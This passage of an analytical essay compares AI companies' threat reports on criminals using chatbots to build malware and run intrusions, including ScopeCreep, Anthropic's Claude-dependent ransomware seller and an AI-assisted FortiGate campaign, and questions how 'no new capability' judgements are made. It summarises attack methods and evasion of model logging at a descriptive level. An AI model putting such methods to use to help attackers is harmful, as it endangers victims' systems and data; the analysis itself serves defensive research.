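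In its system card for the November model, OpenAI rated the model below High in cybersecurity but expected models to reach that level soon. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) described the model as the first launch the company was treating as High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that this model could fully automate cyberattacks and was taking a precautionary approach.

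OpenAI treated a lack of definitive evidence as a reason for caution when it released a powerful model, but its October judgement on what criminals had done with its earlier models offered a lack of evidence as reassurance. The decisions were different, but the uncertainty about what the models could do for an attacker was much the same.

OpenAI also changed its emphasis when it wrote about criminals. Flossman had said in October that AI could help bad actors "at the margins". In April 2026, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* said that malicious actors were using AI to "accelerate malware development", among other things, and that even capable mid-tier systems could provide "meaningful operational advantage". The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because acceleration is an efficiency gain. But in the April document OpenAI was arguing for giving trusted defenders wide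 access to powerful models, and that argument is stronger if attackers already benefit from AI. The October report described OpenAI's success in policing its own product, so it suited the company to find that attackers had benefited little.

By September 2026 OpenAI was describing far greater capabilities. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra was the first model the company had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. It says that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a limited group of testers could use the model's full power.

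Newer versions have continued the trend. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* reports that Astra then passed every test in the AI Security Institute's most demanding cyber range, a simulated corporate network with strong defences. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed them all.

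None of this refutes OpenAI's judgement of October 2025, which concerned what particular people got from the models of that time. A later model's abilities cannot change that. The RAND trial, which tested models available in the same period, also found no clear evidence of new capability. The High and Critical ratings do not measure help with the operator's kind of project, since a thief can steal a bookkeeper's passwords without discovering an unknown flaw in Windows.

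The judgement is a poor guide to what a similar operator could do today. OpenAI's standard also becomes easier to meet as AI spreads. If "publicly available resources" include other companies' chatbots and downloadable models, each new one adds to what a criminal could have found elsewhere. OpenAI could keep truthfully reporting that its models add nothing beyond public resources while AI as a whole makes criminals far more capable.

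## How the case compares with other investigated cases

Other investigations produced kinds of evidence that the October 2025 case lacks, including malware samples, counts of victims and an attacker's own notes. Some of these investigations were by AI companies, which can read what a criminal asked their models, and others were by security teams that found the criminal's servers or victims.

### ScopeCreep

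The closest comparison is ScopeCreep, which OpenAI described in June 2025. A Russian-speaking developer used ChatGPT to work on Windows malware that stole browser passwords and login cookies. The developer disguised it as Crosshair-X, a popular tool that draws an aiming mark on the screen in video games, and posted the fake in a public code repository, where players who downloaded and ran it started a loader.

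The developer signed up with temporary email addresses and, unlike the October operator, abandoned each account after one conversation. This should make detection much harder, because OpenAI looks for patterns of behaviour and one conversation about one bug shows hardly any pattern. OpenAI still caught the developer through what it calls its "scaled cyber abuse detection process", but did not explain how that process connected the accounts.

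Using ChatGPT also exposed the developer. When the malware crashed, the developer pasted the error messages and code into the chat. According to OpenAI's full June report, this let investigators see the developer's tools and live command-and-control servers. OpenAI thought the developer was trying to "speed up" the work and noted that, paradoxically, this had helped it catch the threat early. A simple comparison of hours worked with and without AI leaves out this risk of using a commercial chatbot. A criminal running a downloaded model on their own computer avoids this exposure.

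The October operator also used ChatGPT for debugging, so OpenAI may have learned as much about that operator's servers. If so, it did not publish what it learned.

OpenAI could do more about ScopeCreep than about the October case because it knew where the malware was hosted. It banned the accounts and worked with the code-hosting company to take down the fake gaming tool, whereas it reported no takedown in the October case. The takedown probably protected players more than the bans did, since it stopped downloads from that page, while a banned developer can switch to another chatbot. OpenAI believed the malware was already in use but saw no sign that it had spread widely.

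OpenAI has published no link between the two cases. Both involved Russian speakers who knew Windows well, wanted browser cookies, and used Telegram and proxies, but many criminals fit that description. The account habits are slight evidence that different people were involved, because someone who had just lost a string of carefully separated accounts would probably not become less careful. OpenAI also labelled the propaganda campaign "Stop News" as a returning offender in the October report, but not the malware developer.

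### The Korean-language and Chinese-language cases

Outside research provides firmer evidence for the other two malware cases in the October report. Trellix's *The Coordinated Embassy Hunt* (2025) describes at least 19 phishing emails that attackers sent to embassies between March and July 2025. One was disguised as an invitation to an American Independence Day celebration. The attackers ran much of the operation through private repositories on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and Trellix examined the activity logs and decoy documents stored there.

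Trellix connected the attackers' servers to Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group. But 62% of the activity fitted China's time zone and only 35.5% fitted Korea's, and the attackers stopped work for three days during a Chinese holiday. OpenAI saw activity consistent with the same two time zones in its Korean-language accounts. The matching time zones support the idea that both companies were watching the same people, and the holiday break helps explain why OpenAI would not identify them.

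ChatGPT's role in the activity Trellix researched is unclear, however, because OpenAI could not tie the malicious programs to its models. The operators may still have used ChatGPT for other parts of their work.

The connection is stronger in the Chinese-language case. OpenAI found that details of the users' code overlapped with malware that the security company Volexity calls GOVERSHELL. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* reports that Volexity found five versions of the malware, which progressed from basic remote control to encrypted connections. OpenAI had seen the users ask for help with that kind of encryption.

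Volexity had also concluded that the group used language models. According to the summary on Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware and the groups behind it, Volexity's report says the group used them for phishing emails in several languages. OpenAI knew of Volexity's research, so its investigation was not a blind test of Volexity's conclusion. But the two companies reached compatible conclusions from different evidence, Volexity from the attacks and OpenAI from the group's conversations with ChatGPT.

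OpenAI worded its judgement about the model's contribution differently in each case:

| Case | On new capabilities | On speed or efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| ScopeCreep, June 2025 | The malware's abilities were "not particularly novel" | The developer was trying to "speed up" the work |
| Russian-language, October 2025 | "No evidence" of any beyond public resources | No judgement |
| Korean-language, October 2025 | "No evidence" of any beyond what is public | No judgement |
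| Chinese-language, October 2025 | The model "did not introduce novel offensive capabilities" | The users mainly sought "incremental efficiency" |

The Chinese-language case is the only one in which OpenAI flatly denied that its model had added new capabilities. OpenAI also explained what the users in that case wanted, including fewer language errors and quicker fixes when something failed, but it said much less in the Russian-language case.

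In June 2025, OpenAI also used the "no evidence" sentence about Chinese hacking groups. It said it had "unusually broad visibility" into those groups' work, but it did not claim this about the Russian-speaking operator's work.

### The ransomware seller who seemed to depend on Claude

Anthropic reached a much more alarming judgement about a criminal using its model, Claude. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a UK-based seller of ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. The seller had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The seller charged $400 for the basic program, $800 for a kit with a control panel, and $1,200 for the most expensive product, a crypter, which is a type of tool the operator in OpenAI's case also worked on.

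Anthropic wrote of the seller's "seemingly complete dependency on AI". It said the seller did not appear able to write the encryption, hide the program from security software or work with Windows internals without Claude. That amounts to a new capability for the seller, whereas OpenAI said it had seen no evidence of new capabilities.

The companies applied different tests, though. OpenAI considered whether the same help was available from public sources, while Anthropic considered whether this person could have done the work alone. Anthropic identifies several of the seller's evasion techniques by names that security researchers already used, so under OpenAI's test the model might well have given the seller nothing new, even if the seller could not have built a working product without it.

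Anthropic's conclusion also has a weakness, because a competent programmer who hands all the work to Claude can look much like someone who can't program. Failed attempts from before the seller had AI would be better evidence, but Anthropic published none. It reproduced some of the seller's advertisements without reporting how many people bought the ransomware or whether anyone used it.

The same report describes a case closer to OpenAI's. Anthropic considered another Russian-speaking developer knowledgeable about Windows but heavily reliant on Claude to write the code, which would also fit OpenAI's description of its operator. The malware took screenshots, sent out data, used Telegram for command and control, and was disguised as Zoom or a cryptocurrency trading tool.

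Samples of this malware appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude generating the code. Anthropic could therefore connect a conversation to a finished file, which OpenAI did not do in the October case. The samples came from Russia, the UK and Ukraine, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the developer might already be infecting people. The developer could have uploaded some of them as tests, since malware writers sometimes check whether antivirus software recognises their work. Uploads from three countries make it less likely that tests explain all the samples, although one person can use proxies to appear to be in several places.

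AI companies learn much more about an attack when a criminal has the model carry it out than when the model only helps with the code. In a case Anthropic investigated, someone used Claude Code to break into networks, steal data and work out how much ransom to demand. Anthropic could see that the operation had potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, with some demands above $500,000. The Russian-speaking criminals in OpenAI's case used ChatGPT only to write and fix code.

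### Amazon's firewall investigation

Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group, who seemed to be motivated by money. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These firewalls, made by Fortinet, control what can enter an organisation's network, and they also held passwords and a description of that network.

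The owners had left the firewalls' management pages open to the internet and protected them with weak passwords and no second login step, so the attacker did not need to exploit any flaw in the firewalls. Inside some networks, the attacker copied entire databases of passwords and went after backup servers. Criminals often do this before deploying ransomware, because a company with working backups has less reason to pay.

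AWS learned this because the attacker had left attack plans, victims' data and source code on a server that anyone could access. The files showed that the attacker used at least two commercial AI services, one to write tools and plan attacks and another for help when stuck inside a network. In one instance, the attacker gave an AI service a complete map of a victim's systems, with working passwords, and asked for a plan to get into the systems not yet reached.

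The attacker who compromised 600 FortiGate firewalls used two AI services, so neither provider could have seen the whole operation in its own logs. The Record's *Russian-speaking hackers used gen AI tools to compromise 600 firewalls, Amazon says* notes that Amazon did not identify the services. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* names DeepSeek and Claude, citing a separate investigation by the security company Hunt.io. Assured (2026) reports that the attacker's logs covered more than 2,500 potential targets in over 100 countries, so the attacker had considered many more networks than the 600 firewalls Amazon counted.

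The attacker's notes on the server also describe attempts that failed because the victim had updated its software or closed the relevant connection. A model provider would rarely get such a record. AWS rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The AI services produced technically accurate commands, but the attacker struggled when a network differed from the plan and usually moved on to an easier victim.

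The attacker concluded that one company's important systems were "well-protected". This is useful evidence about the limits of AI help in early 2026, because the attacker wanted the attack to succeed and had no reason to play down what the tools could do.

But AWS could not learn everything about the conversations from the files. It recognised much of the code as AI-generated by its style, such as comments that only repeated the name of the function that followed. It did not report how often the models refused or how the attacker got around refusals. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had a similar problem when it examined another attacker's exposed server. The attacker had set OpenAI's coding tool Codex to store less, and Unit 42 recovered no Codex chat logs. The setting did not affect the records in OpenAI's safety systems, so OpenAI could still have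 had evidence that Unit 42 lacked.

AWS concluded that AI had let the attacker work at a scale that would previously have taken a larger and more skilled team. This is an informed judgement, but AWS had no comparison with the same attacker working without AI. Criminals automated password guessing long before chatbots, and a competent one might have broken into hundreds of badly protected firewalls without AI. There is stronger evidence that AI contributed a lot to the many custom tools that sorted the stolen data and mapped each network, because AWS found that the attacker struggled with custom development.

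The Amazon case shows that OpenAI's standard is a poor measure of harm. AWS describes the attack techniques as well known, so an AI company looking only at this attacker's conversations could have correctly found no capability beyond public sources, even though the attacker broke into about 15 firewalls a day.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show whether OpenAI's operator was typical. The largest published collection of comparable cases is Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), which analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67.3%) were used to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware, and only 54 (6.5%) were used to move between machines inside a victim's network.

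In the longer version, Guru and colleagues found that the people behind 84.4% of the accounts wanted help avoiding defences. The operator in OpenAI's report was ordinary by these measures, since writing malware and disguising it were the most common activities in the collection.

The accounts also appeared to become more dangerous. Guru and colleagues scored each one on how threatening the user was, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The researchers also saw more specialised users building remote-access trojans in the second period, and more people of low or moderate skill using Claude during live attacks.

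Like OpenAI's count of disrupted networks, these figures cover only people the company caught, and Anthropic also had to know enough about them to analyse. The share of all criminals using Claude who write malware may be well above or below 67.3%. Malware code is relatively easy to recognise, which would inflate the figure, but the figure would be too low if Anthropic missed people who asked for one harmless-looking piece at a time.

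Selection can also create a trend. Suppose 1,000 criminals use a model in each of two six-month periods, and 300 of them are higher-risk both times. In the first period the company catches a fifth of all the criminals, so it bans 60 higher-risk users and 140 others, and the higher-risk share of bans is 30%. In the second it gets better at spotting dangerous behaviour and catches half of the higher-risk users but still only a fifth of the rest. It now bans 150 higher-risk users and 140 others, so the share rises to 52% although the criminals have not changed.

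Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also point to a change in what people asked for, including an 8.9% increase in requests for help with finding user accounts inside a network. But that increase was measured in the same set of banned accounts, so better detection could have produced it too. Requests for help inside a victim's network also tend to go with higher scores, so the increase in these requests and the increase in high-risk users are partly the same finding.

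The rise could still be real, and it fits what AWS found in early 2026, when an attacker of limited skill was using AI inside victims' networks. But selection bias affects that case too. AWS saw so much because the attacker left a server full of plans and passwords unprotected, and people who make that mistake are probably less skilled than average. Criminals who combine AI with real expertise are harder to find, whether investigators look at AI use or at attacks, so the published cases may underrepresent the people whom AI helps most.
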